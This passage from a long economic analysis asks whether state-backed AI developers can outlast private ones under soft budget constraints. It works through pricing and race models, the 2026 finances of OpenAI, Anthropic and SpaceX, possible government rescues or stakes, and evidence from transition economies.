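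A state-backed firm whose funder never stops can drive out rivals by making their results look bad, and rivals can't do the same to it. A private bank could in principle offer the same protection by promising to lend whatever happened. Bolton and colleagues explain that it won't, because money that is certain to arrive even after a default does nothing to restrain the people who spend it. A soft budget constraint amounts to such a promise, except that the funder never chose to make it, so it protects the firm from predators but also encourages bad habits.

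### Why a public enterprise may sell below cost

Bolton and colleagues define a predatory price as one that pays only because of the harm it does to competition. Sappington and Sidak (2003), in *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises*, show that a state firm may charge less than cost without any such plan. The managers in their model want the firm to be large as well as profitable, since people judge a manager by the size of the operation, and no shareholder or takeover threatens them if profits suffer. Let w be the weight that the firm puts on revenue, with the remaining 1 − w on profit. If p is the price, Q the quantity sold and C the total cost, the firm maximises

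pQ − (1 − w)C.

It counts all of its revenue but only a fraction of its costs, so it behaves as if somebody were subsidising them. Its price works out at

p = (1 − w) × c × ε/(ε − 1),

where c is the cost of one more unit and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. With a unit cost of $10 and ε equal to 3, a firm that cared only for profit would charge $15. A firm that gave revenue and profit equal weight would charge $7.50 and lose $2.50 on every unit. A private rival that could make the same thing for $8 would lose money if it matched that price, even though it is the more efficient of the two.

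An ordinary predator must eventually raise its prices to recover its losses, and a rival that knows this may stay in the market. The managers of Sappington and Sidak's firm like the low price for its own sake, so they can credibly promise to charge it indefinitely, whether or not rivals leave. They also have stronger reasons than a profit-seeker to overspend on equipment that lowers the cost of each extra unit, and to raise their rivals' costs, for instance by lobbying for rules that burden those rivals.

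Selling below cost depends on what the managers want and on someone covering the losses. A public enterprise that sought the greatest combined benefit for consumers and producers would not generally do it, while a private firm whose shareholders could not control its managers might well. If the funder sets a minimum profit and lets the managers maximize revenue subject to it, a lower minimum allows a lower price, until revenue reaches its maximum. A ministry that judged an AI developer by its number of users and gave little weight to its losses would encourage this kind of pricing.

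### Subsidies that make a rival retreat

A government may also pay a firm to discourage a foreign competitor. The economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer worked out the theory in the early 1980s. Suppose two developers in different countries are considering the same new model. Either would earn $60 billion by building it alone, but if both build it, each loses $4 billion. One government promises its developer $6 billion if it builds. That developer will now build whatever the other does, because even if both build, it comes out $2 billion ahead. The other developer would lose $4 billion by building, so it stays out, and the $6 billion subsidy secures a $60 billion profit for the first developer.

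This is a planned subsidy, and it works better than a rescue would because the foreign developer has to know about the support before deciding whether to build. But the other government can make the same calculation. If both governments pay, both developers build and each makes $2 billion, while each treasury spends $6 billion, so each country ends up $4 billion worse off than if neither developer had built anything.

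A rival does not always retreat, however. Lin (2022), in *Accelerability vs. Scalability*, models a race in which faster spending brings a discovery sooner and the first firm to make it takes everything. A firm that meets a rival with unlimited access to money spends more, because it can no longer hope to win late. In one of Lin's numerical examples, a firm with no financial limits spends 6.8 a year when it is alone and 35.5 when it faces another like it. The value of its project falls from 52.6 to 21.7, but it stays in the race. If the second firm to succeed can also earn a profitable share of the market, each firm instead spends less as the other spends more. A subsidy to one AI developer might therefore slow its foreign rivals if second place is profitable, and speed them up if second place earns nothing.

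### A race in billions of dollars

A research race differs from the ferry crossing because a firm can win it while its rivals are still competing. Suppose an AI developer spends $25 billion a year, net of its revenue, for a 10 per cent chance each year of a breakthrough worth $200 billion. The expected gain from another year is $20 billion, which is less than the cost, so private investors stop funding it. A government that values winning at a further $150 billion, for reasons of national security, expects to gain $35 billion and continues.

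If the developer has grown careless because it expects a rescue, its yearly chance may be only 6 per cent. The government then expects $21 billion, and if it counts its costs properly, it stops as well. But the decision may belong to a ministry that would lose jobs and be blamed if it closed the developer. If avoiding that is worth $5 billion a year to the ministry, its total is $26 billion, so it continues and the state loses $4 billion a year.

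| Who decides | Value of winning ($bn) | Yearly chance | Expected gain from a year ($bn) | Decision at a cost of $25bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investors | 200 | 10% | 20 | Stop |
| State, careful developer | 350 | 10% | 35 | Continue |
| State, careless developer | 350 | 6% | 21 | Stop |
| Ministry, careless developer | 350 | 6% | 21 + 5 in jobs and avoided blame | Continue |

A funder may also keep spending because it is more patient. If the breakthrough would bring in $20 billion a year for ever, it is worth $200 billion to investors who discount the future at 10 per cent a year, but $400 billion to a government that discounts it at 5 per cent. If another year of funding has a 10 per cent chance of success, its expected value to that government is $40 billion, enough for the government to continue even if it ignored national security.

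A funder may outlast private investors because it values winning more, because it is more patient, or because it cannot stop. Only the inability to stop is a soft budget constraint. The funders in the table differ in how far the odds can fall before they stop. Private investors need at least a 12.5 per cent chance each year, the government that adds $150 billion for security needs about 7.1 per cent, and the ministry needs about 5.7 per cent. Being unable to stop lowers the minimum chance required by 1.4 percentage points, while the accompanying carelessness lowers the developer's actual chance by four percentage points. Other numbers would give a different balance, but in this example most of the endurance comes from valuing the prize highly rather than from being unable to stop.

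### Whether a permanent rival drives private money out

People who expect the state to outlast private developers often add that its staying power will scare investors away. It did so with the ferries. In a research race, whether it does depends on how the developers' chances of success and revenues change while they compete.

Take first a memoryless race, in which the chance of success next year depends on what a developer spends next year and not on anything it has done before. Lin gives the value of such a race, to a firm that can always raise money, as

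V = (λ₁u − R) / (r + λ₁ + λ₂),

where u is the prize, R the firm's yearly spending, r its discount rate, λ₁ its own yearly rate of success and λ₂ its rival's. The rival appears only in the bottom half of the fraction. It can shrink the value of the race but cannot turn a gain into a loss.

A private developer with a 15 per cent chance of success each year, a prize of $200 billion and costs of $25 billion a year expects to gain $5 billion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the race is worth $25 billion to the developer if it has no rival, and about $17 billion if it faces a state-backed rival that never leaves and has a 10 per cent chance of success each year. The developer stays in because, although the rival may end the race early, the developer's spending would end then too. The private investors in the table do leave, but they would have left even without a rival.

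A permanent rival can still deter new investment. If entering the race meant first spending $20 billion on a data centre with no resale value, the same developer would enter if it stood to earn $25 billion without a state-backed rival, but not if competing with one reduced that to $17 billion. Investors face a similar choice repeatedly where each new generation of models needs new buildings and chips.

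The result changes if the rival cuts prices. Suppose the private developer spends $40 billion a year and earns $15 billion from its existing models, for a net cost of $25 billion. If a state-backed rival gives away a model nearly as good and the developer's revenue falls to $5 billion, its net cost rises to $35 billion. An expected gain of $30 billion no longer covers that cost, so investors stop funding the developer.

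The result also changes if leads accumulate. Suppose the $200 billion prize requires two successive breakthroughs, and each developer pays $15 billion a year for a 20 per cent rate of success at each step. With the same discount rate, a developer alone in the race and one step from the end has a project worth $100 billion. When it is still two steps away, another year of work is worth 20 per cent of that, or $20 billion, so it keeps going. But if a rival that will never leave is one step ahead, catching up would only bring the developer to a level race, worth about $56 billion to each side. A 20 per cent chance of that is worth $11 billion a year, less than the $15 billion it costs, so the developer drops out.

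Accumulation helps whichever firm is ahead, though. In this example, a state-backed developer that was behind would not threaten a private leader just by persisting. Its persistence would help only if something else, such as a crash, made the leader pause long enough to be overtaken.

### Which of these describes AI

Wang reports that competition among Chinese developers cut the price of using their models through an online interface by more than 90 per cent. Open weights also make low prices last longer, because a developer cannot take back copies of a model it has published. But much of this competition comes from firms with commercial reasons for low prices. Kotasthane and colleagues note that Alibaba, a private company, publishes its models freely and earns money from the cloud computing that people buy to run them. They also describe value moving from models to the software that lets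 models use tools and act for customers, where American developers may have an advantage because customers must trust the supplier with their passwords and accounts. Free models therefore take away only part of a private developer's revenue.

The evidence on whether leads accumulate is mixed. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open models spread through Chinese factories, logistics and robotics and generate real-world data. If developers can use those data to improve their next models, and rivals cannot get them, a lead in industrial AI could grow each year. But followers have caught up quickly in the models themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues quote an estimate by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the leading American ones,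 and produce models 90 to 95 per cent as capable six to nine months later. One reason they give is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lead that mostly disappears within nine months is hard to turn into a permanent advantage. Distillation also makes it harder for a follower to outlast a leader, because if the leader stopped, the follower would have to fund discoveries itself.

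Tolerance of losses gives state-backed firms an advantage only if no one has won by the time private investors withdraw. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) cites analysts at the investment bank CICC, who put recent private and state spending on AI at $165 billion in China and $563 billion in the United States. They add that state and private capital have different horizons and expect different returns. Suppose that greater spending gave American developers together a 30 per cent chance of a decisive breakthrough each year, and Chinese developers 10 per cent. The chance that neither side succeeded would be 63 per cent in any one year and about 25 per cent over three years. If private investors gave up after three years, the state's patience would therefore matter in only about a quarter of cases.

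Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) reverses the usual argument by treating an exuberant stock market as a useful source of money for AI. Investors would otherwise put in too little, because they cannot charge for all the ways AI benefits society. China has no such market, so it must use state finance and bank credit just to avoid falling behind. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes China as betting on models for particular commercial uses, which it expects to pay off sooner than frontier models. A country making that bet is not waiting for its rivals to collapse at the frontier, though it might still take their customers if they did.

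Fear of a crash may also make private developers faster. Lin considers a race between a firm with unlimited access to money and one that must stop when its own income no longer covers its research. In the basic example, the limited firm spends 28.8 a year, slightly less than the unlimited firm's 30.1. Lin then adds a risk that the limited firm will suddenly lose all its income, on average once in ten years. The limited firm raises its spending to 29.4, because holding back would not protect it from such a shock. The unlimited firm cuts its spending to 24.4, because it can wait for the shock to happen. The limited firm is now more likely to make the discovery first, even though it is also more likely to run out of money. The effect would probably be weaker for large American developers, which can borrow and sell shares, while Lin's limited firm can do neither.

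## The case that private money tolerates losses just as long

Some private owners tolerate losses for years, so a state-backed firm will not necessarily outlast its private rivals. Meta, the owner of Facebook, lost about $77 billion between 2021 and 2025 on Reality Labs, its division for virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. The division's losses grew every year, including 2022, when Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds. Advertising profits covered the losses, and other shareholders could not force Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, to stop, because he controls most of the votes.

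On this view, how long a firm keeps running losses depends on how much its funder can spend and whether anyone can overrule the funder. Both vary as much among private companies as between private companies and ministries.

### Soft budgets without a state

Kornai, Maskin and Roland argued in their 2003 survey that soft budget constraints also occur in private conglomerates, banks, and firms that seem too big to fail. A division of a conglomerate resembles a Hungarian state factory because its managers can ask head office for money that other divisions have earned. If one division earns $12 billion and another loses $3 billion, and the published accounts do not separate them, shareholders see only the combined profit of $9 billion.

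This protection lasts only as long as the other profits do. The economist Owen Lamont found that when the price of oil halved in 1986, leaving American oil companies with less cash, they also cut investment in their other businesses, including some unrelated to oil.

Private banks have kept failing firms alive on a large scale. After Japanese property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, banks went on lending to insolvent companies because calling in the loans would have forced the banks to report losses they could not afford. The economists Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap estimated in 2008 that about 30 per cent of listed non-financial firms depended on such lending in the early 2000s. Japanese regulators tolerated the practice, however, so the state played some part.

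A firm that seems too big to fail can borrow more cheaply long before anyone rescues it. If lenders think a firm has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting each year, and that they would lose 60 per cent of their money if it did, they need about three percentage points of extra interest to break even. If they also think the government would repay them in two out of three defaults, they need only one point. On $100 billion of debt, the firm saves $2 billion a year. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies with private shareholders, borrowed cheaply for decades because lenders believed the government would repay them, although the companies' bonds carried a statement that the government did not guarantee them. The government took control of both companies in September 2008 and eventually put in about $190 billion.

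Investors who expect no government help may also refinance a poor project, for the reason Dewatripont and Maskin gave, and new investors may join them. For example, a developer might have spent $60 billion and need $20 billion more to finish a product that would make the business worth $30 billion. An outsider who invested the $20 billion for 80 per cent of the shares would hold a stake worth $24 billion. The earlier investors would keep a stake worth $6 billion, which may be more than they could get by selling the equipment.

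Suppliers have another reason to invest, because the developer may spend the money on their products. A chipmaker that pays $20 billion for shares worth $15 billion still comes out ahead if it makes $8 billion in profit on the equipment the developer buys with that money. Two of OpenAI's largest recent investors, Amazon and Nvidia, also sell it computing power or chips.

### What the American developers lose

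Three leading American AI developers have raised huge sums from investors: OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI, which became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Their results for the third quarter of 2026 differ widely. Dina (2026) reports OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* and their operating losses in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Gerut (2026) reports SpaceX's results in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the proceeds of the two public share sales, and the AI news site youraireference.pages.dev (2026) gives the size of OpenAI's private one.

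| | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Operating result | Latest large share sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10bn | −$13.5bn | $122bn, private, March 2026 |
| Anthropic | $17bn | −$0.6bn | $81.3bn, public, November 2026 |
| SpaceX | $14.6bn, of which AI $7.6bn | +$2.8bn | $75bn, public, June 2026 |

Anthropic had also raised $65 billion privately in the spring, so investors gave or promised the three companies a total of $343 billion within nine months. SpaceX will spend some of its share on rockets and satellites, but the total is still about twice the $165 billion that CICC's analysts estimate for recent Chinese spending on AI, state and private combined.

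OpenAI depends most on its investors' patience. Its loss of $13.5 billion includes share-based pay, according to 界面's *OpenAI据悉预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元，远高于年初预期* (2026). Without that pay, the loss was $10.9 billion, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. For all of 2025, OpenAI's audited accounts showed an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. The writer Ed Zitron made those accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

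OpenAI has also spent far more than it planned. It used $8 billion of cash in 2025 and forecast in February 2026 that it would use about $25 billion that year, according to *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. By December it expected to use $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported. A Hungarian manager who overspent by 80 per cent would have expected the ministry to cover the excess. OpenAI's managers may not have expected a rescue, because the $122 billion that investors promised in March exceeds the $85 billion the company expects to use in the two years. But Amazon attached conditions to $35 billion of what it promised, and without that sum the round would barely cover the two years.

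Anthropic needed patient investors more in 2025 than it did a year later. In 2025 it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*). In the first half of 2026 its operating loss shrank to $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash, according to the document it filed before selling shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

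A private developer that roughly breaks even weakens the endurance argument more than a patient investor does. A state-backed rival hoping to outlast such a developer would be waiting for investors to stop covering losses that have almost disappeared. But Anthropic has warned that it expects further losses, and its $518 billion of planned spending makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

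xAI's results are harder to judge because SpaceX rents out much of its computing power. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) shows that the AI division spent more than twice its revenue on buildings and equipment in the quarter. One of its customers is Anthropic, which agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to the investment site inter.capital. If Anthropic paid in full, it supplied about half of the division's revenue. A developer's loss is often another technology company's income, so investors who stopped funding one developer would also damage the accounts of its suppliers, some of which are its rivals.

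### Companies that pay for AI out of other profits

Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the full year, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. Google, whose models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, is one of the strongest private developers and doesn't need venture capital.

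These companies are profitable, but their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, is shrinking. For the four together, it fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google has also started to use outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI.

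Shareholders have begun to object. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 13 per cent on 29 October 2026, the worst trading day in its history (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's shares fell by about 7 per cent the same evening, after the company reported that free cash flow over twelve months had gone from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Spending on AI was one cause. Another was that Google's search revenue had grown by 12 per cent when analysts expected 15. Some investors feared that AI was taking customers from the search business that funds it, which would put Google in the position of Lamont's oil companies.

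But a fall in the share price doesn't stop a company from spending. The founders of Alphabet and Meta control a majority of the votes at their companies. At Amazon, where no one has such control, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors "We can fund this plan" and expected to spend meaningfully more in 2027. Fitzgerald reports that Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. So these private funders have much of a ministry's freedom to keep spending, and some have committed themselves to doing so, but they can spend only what their other businesses earn or what they can borrow.

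### Governments among the private investors

Part of the private money comes from sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Singapore's fund GIC jointly led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund controls, supplied $3 billion of the $20 billion that xAI raised just before SpaceX took it over.

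Developers usually name their investors without revealing how much each one paid, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact sovereign share. Amazon, Nvidia and Japan's SoftBank promised $110 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026, so sovereign funds can have directly bought at most about a tenth of that round. Sovereign funds are important investors, but they are not the industry's main source of money.

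In a 2025 message to staff, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the Middle East could supply $100 billion or more in capital. He thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without that money, though he disliked the idea of enriching authoritarian rulers.

Sovereign ownership makes the line between state-backed and private developers less clear. In most of these rounds, a sovereign fund paid the same price as the private investors beside it, so the developer got nothing the market would not have provided. The developer would gain a state's tolerance for losses only if the fund kept investing after the others had stopped, and the 2008 financial crisis gives little reason to expect that. In late 2007 and early 2008, funds from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and China invested many billions of dollars in Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, which had lost heavily on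 mortgages. The shares kept falling, and most of the later rescue money came from the American government. A foreign state that buys shares for profit has little reason to care whether an American company survives, though an interest in the company's technology might change that.

### What happened when private money stopped

Private investors have abandoned a huge technology boom before. After Congress opened American telephone markets to competition in 1996, telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion (close to $1 trillion in today's prices) in about five years, much of it borrowed and much of it spent on fibre-optic cable. The four technology companies' spending for 2026 alone is about three-quarters of that inflation-adjusted total.

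Several things ended the telecoms boom. Technology shares began to fall in March 2000, and the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to 6.5 per cent by May. Lenders then looked harder at companies' forecasts of internet traffic. Companies had planned for traffic to double every hundred days, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calculated that it was doubling about once a year. Several companies had laid cable along the same routes, so prices collapsed. American telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. WorldCom, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 after admitting to accounting fraud.

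A private funder may refinance a company for a long time and then stop abruptly, as Lucent did with Winstar. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, agreed to lend the young company up to $2 billion, largely so that Winstar could buy Lucent's products. In April 2001 Lucent refused a further advance of about $90 million, and Winstar missed an interest payment and filed for bankruptcy that month. Lucent had reason to continue, since it had already lent Winstar money and would lose sales by stopping, but its own finances were by then too weak.

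Telecoms companies owed fixed payments to lenders, whereas an AI developer that has sold shares doesn't owe its investors payment on any particular date. This makes AI companies less fragile, but they are borrowing more. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that SpaceX's debt will rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

A state-owned investor also profited from the collapse. Global Crossing had spent billions of dollars on a worldwide fibre network before it failed in January 2002. ST Telemedia, which the Singaporean state owns through its holding company Temasek, bought 61.5 per cent of the reorganised company for $250 million. ST Telemedia needed cash when others had none, but it did not have to tolerate the earlier losses. A government that wanted American AI assets after a crash could try the same, although Washington would probably object to more buyers now than it did then.

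### Whether Washington would rescue a private developer

If the American government would cover a private developer's losses, the developer is effectively state-backed already. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, raised the possibility at a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2025, when she spoke of a government "backstop", meaning a guarantee that would help OpenAI borrow more of the cost of its chips at lower interest rates. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments and that the word had muddied her point. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

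Nine days before Friar's remark, however, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres, and to offer grants and loan guarantees to manufacturers of equipment such as transformers. Friar's word was so sensitive because a guarantee, unlike a planned subsidy such as a tax credit, costs the government most when borrowers default.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, answered that there would be no federal bailout. He reasoned that America had at least five major developers, so others would replace any that failed. In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Altman asking for an assurance that OpenAI would not seek a bailout. Opponents in both parties were trying to rule one out while managers and lenders were still deciding how much risk to take.

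Their statements do not bind a future president, though, and Sacks's reasoning works only if developers fail one at a time. A general loss of confidence would hit all five at once, along with the companies that have built data centres for them. OpenAI alone has committed to $750 billion of computing through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If it could not pay, its suppliers and their lenders would ask for help too. The federal government might then save the data centres and the banks but let the developer's shareholders lose everything. That would protect the economy while leaving the developer's owners with a fairly hard budget constraint.

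### A share of the gains and a promise to cover losses

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the American government 5 per cent of its shares. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values that stake at $42.6 billion. It adds that other developers might have to do the same, that the plan may need an act of Congress, and that OpenAI first approached the White House more than a year earlier. Trump had told reporters in June that such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". In a TIME interview published in October, he ruled out nationalising the leading developers. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in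 the company.

Trump's model is the government's deal with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government took about 10 per cent of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion of grants it had already awarded, and Trump now says the deal has gained about $60 billion.

A government promises to cover losses when it guarantees a company's debt, but not when it owns shares. A government that had received 5 per cent of OpenAI's shares for free would gain $42.6 billion if the company doubled in value and lose only those shares if it failed. A government that had instead guaranteed $100 billion of OpenAI's debt would gain nothing if the company succeeded and might have to pay the full amount if it failed.

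Critics suspect that a stake would lead to a promise of rescue anyway, and a simple example partly supports them. Suppose a $50 billion rescue would save a company worth $400 billion, and the government values the jobs and technology it would protect at $35 billion. A government without shares would refuse. One that owned 5 per cent would also save its own $20 billion holding, which brings the benefit to $55 billion, so it would pay. The stake changes the decision only because the other benefits were already close to the cost of the rescue.

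Officials' reputations could matter more than the arithmetic. A president who has publicly counted the profits on a stake will be embarrassed if the shares become worthless, much as Hungarian officials disliked admitting that they had approved a bad plant. Lenders may also infer from the government's stake that it would rescue the firm, and so offer cheaper loans, even if no official has promised a rescue.

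Special rights attached to a government stake could soften the budget constraint further. U.S. Steel gave the government a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures. Deutscher considers it unclear whether officials would want something similar from AI developers. If they obtained such rights and used them to stop a failing developer from selling its chips or models to the highest bidder, closure would recover less money, and a rescue would look better by comparison.

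However, American governments have rescued many companies in which they held no shares. In 1979 Congress guaranteed $1.5 billion of loans to the carmaker Chrysler in return for rights to buy its shares, and the Treasury later earned about $311 million from those rights. When the government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it demanded a stake of almost 80 per cent. In these cases, as with Fannie Mae, the government stepped in because the company was large and it feared the consequences of failure, and it gained its claim on the shares through the rescue. Washington has also taken stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, but it seems unlikely that it would rescue all of them.

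A small government stake without special rights would therefore probably raise the expectation of a rescue, but only a little. OpenAI's size, its debts to suppliers and the government's wish to stay ahead of China would raise it far more, whether or not the government held shares.

### Who can actually stop

The main reply to the whole case is that private investors can refuse more money at every funding round, while a ministry that has begun to pay often cannot. OpenAI's recent experience shows investors using that freedom. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company gave an annualised revenue figure $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month before. By December it had cut its target for new funds to $20 billion and postponed its public share sale until 2027, and *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than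 It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a round that "keeps shrinking". Managers with a soft budget constraint would not expect bad news to reduce or delay their funding in this way.

Investors have not abandoned the company, though. According to unverified figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026), OpenAI is seeking the $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 50 per cent higher than in March. The investors who became warier of OpenAI did not lose interest in AI. Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above their offer price on their first day, when American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Private money as a whole may last a long time because investors can leave one developer for another, as Wang's account of China suggests state money does.

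The freedom to stop also makes private funding more fragile than its size suggests. An investor who pays $2 billion now usually needs other investors to pay next year. Suppose the shares will be worth $3 billion if the next round succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investment then makes sense only if the next round has at least a two in three chance of success. If the investor's estimate of that chance falls from 70 to 60 per cent, the investor refuses, even though the technology has not changed. Others who see the refusal become less confident too. A funder that controls both years' budgets, whether a ministry or a rich parent company, does not have to guess whether others will pay, so it can keep funding a developer through a panic that would ruin an independent one with the same prospects.

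Long contracts do not solve this problem, because they bind the developer and not its investors. OpenAI has promised suppliers $750 billion, most of which it will have to earn or raise later. If investors refuse to provide enough of it, OpenAI cannot just cut its spending to match its income and must renegotiate or default. By contrast, inter.capital reports that either side can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore cut its costs quickly in a crisis, but SpaceX would lose that income.

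The claim that private money lasts as long as public money is much stronger for some developers than for others. Google can fund a long race as long as search and cloud computing earn enough, and its other shareholders cannot outvote its founders. Anthropic comes close to covering its own running costs. OpenAI still needs large sums from people who can refuse, so it is the American developer that a state-backed rival with a reliable funder would have the best chance of outlasting. But the rival would gain little from OpenAI's failure if Google or Anthropic took over OpenAI's customers and hired its researchers.

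## Whether state firms are rescued in practice and expect to be

The claim that a ministry, unlike an investor, cannot stop paying has to be checked against what governments have done. After 1989, thousands of state firms in the former socialist countries ran into financial trouble at about the same time, which gave economists many cases to compare. More cases have since come from China, first from its factories and later from its bond market. Governments rescued many of these firms and abandoned many others.

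### Signs of a soft budget

Djankov and Murrell (2002), in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, said that a good measure of budget softness should capture what managers expect and count only help that depends on the firm being in trouble. Few of the studies they reviewed came close to meeting both requirements. Most relied on items in firms' accounts, and all the usual indicators have weaknesses.

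| Indicator | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Subsidies in the state budget | Some compensate profitable firms for price controls, and much support never passes through the budget |
| Unpaid taxes | The tax office may be too weak to collect them, whatever the government wants |
| New loans to firms in distress | The bank may have good reason to expect repayment |
| Survival of loss-making firms | Their owners may simply be patient |
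| Number of bankruptcies | A boom also produces few, and a bankrupt firm may go on operating |
| What managers say they expect | They may be wrong, or embarrassed to admit it |

A government can also move its support from one row of the table to another. Suppose a ministry pays a steelworks a $100 million subsidy one year. The next year it pays $20 million, but the tax office stops collecting $90 million that the steelworks owes. Recorded subsidies fall by 80 per cent, but total support rises to $110 million.

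In *Government Subsidies to Enterprises in Central and Eastern Europe*, Mark Schaffer found that firms received large support of this hidden kind after the end of socialism. Budget subsidies had become fairly small, and manufacturers received few of them. But in Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, unpaid taxes had built up to between 5 and 10 per cent of national income and were growing by about 2 per cent of national income a year.

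The main channel of support also differed by country. Studies collected by Djankov and Murrell found that state banks kept loss-making firms in business in Romania and Bulgaria, while Polish firms mostly fell behind on tax and social security payments, and Russian firms got tax exemptions from local governments. A researcher who looked only at bank lending would have concluded that Polish and Russian firms faced hard budget constraints.

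One way around the problem is to test whether support responds to losses, rather than measure its size. Eggleston and Shen did this in *Soft Budget Constraints in China*, using data on 276 general hospitals in Guangdong province from 2002 and 2004. Hospitals with lower net revenue were more likely to receive government money afterwards, even after controlling for size and ownership. A subsidy fixed in advance would not normally follow this pattern.

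### Chinese firms that did not cut their losses

Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, tested whether Chinese state firms that lost money during the reform period responded by cutting costs. Workers outside production, investments with below-average returns, and bonuses above government limits all added significantly to losses, and Li and Liang found no evidence that firms reduced any of the three when losses appeared.

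According to Djankov and Murrell's summary, the sample covered 681 firms between 1980 and 1994, and removing all the non-production workers would have avoided 38 per cent of the losses. Excess bonuses accounted for 39 per cent. Without the poor investments, the average profit margin would have risen from minus 8.7 per cent to plus 2.3 per cent.

The figure for workers is probably too high, because Li and Liang assumed that non-production workers added nothing to output. That group included cleaners, whom a factory needs, as well as political counsellors. Li and Liang also did not observe what managers believed. Djankov and Murrell inferred that every firm in distress expected a rescue, but a manager who was not allowed to dismiss anybody would have kept the same workers without expecting one. The bonuses are better evidence that managers expected a rescue. They exceeded what the state permitted,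 so managers cannot have paid them on its orders, and managers kept paying them while their firms lost money.

### What Mongolian managers expected

Only one of these studies came close to measuring expectations directly. In mid-1996, Anderson, Korsun and Murrell (2000), in *Which Enterprises (Believe They) Have Soft Budgets?*, surveyed the directors of 249 large Mongolian enterprises that had recently gone through mass privatisation. They asked each director to imagine that bad market conditions had suddenly reduced revenue and put jobs at risk, and to rate the government's response from 0 (it would do nothing) to 10 (it would make up the whole shortfall). They attributed the shortfall to the market so that no director had to admit to mismanagement. More than 99 per cent of the firms approached took part.

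Nearly three-quarters of the directors answered 0, although most of the same firms would have had soft budgets in 1990. Only 2.4 per cent expected the government to cover everything. The answers depended heavily on who still owned shares. (The last two rows overlap with the two above them, because they sort the same state holdings by level of government.)

| Remaining state ownership | Directors expecting no help | Average share of lost revenue they expected back |
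|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 7.5% |
| Minority stake | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| Majority stake | 57.7% | 24.1% |
| Any central government stake | 52.9% | 24.4% |
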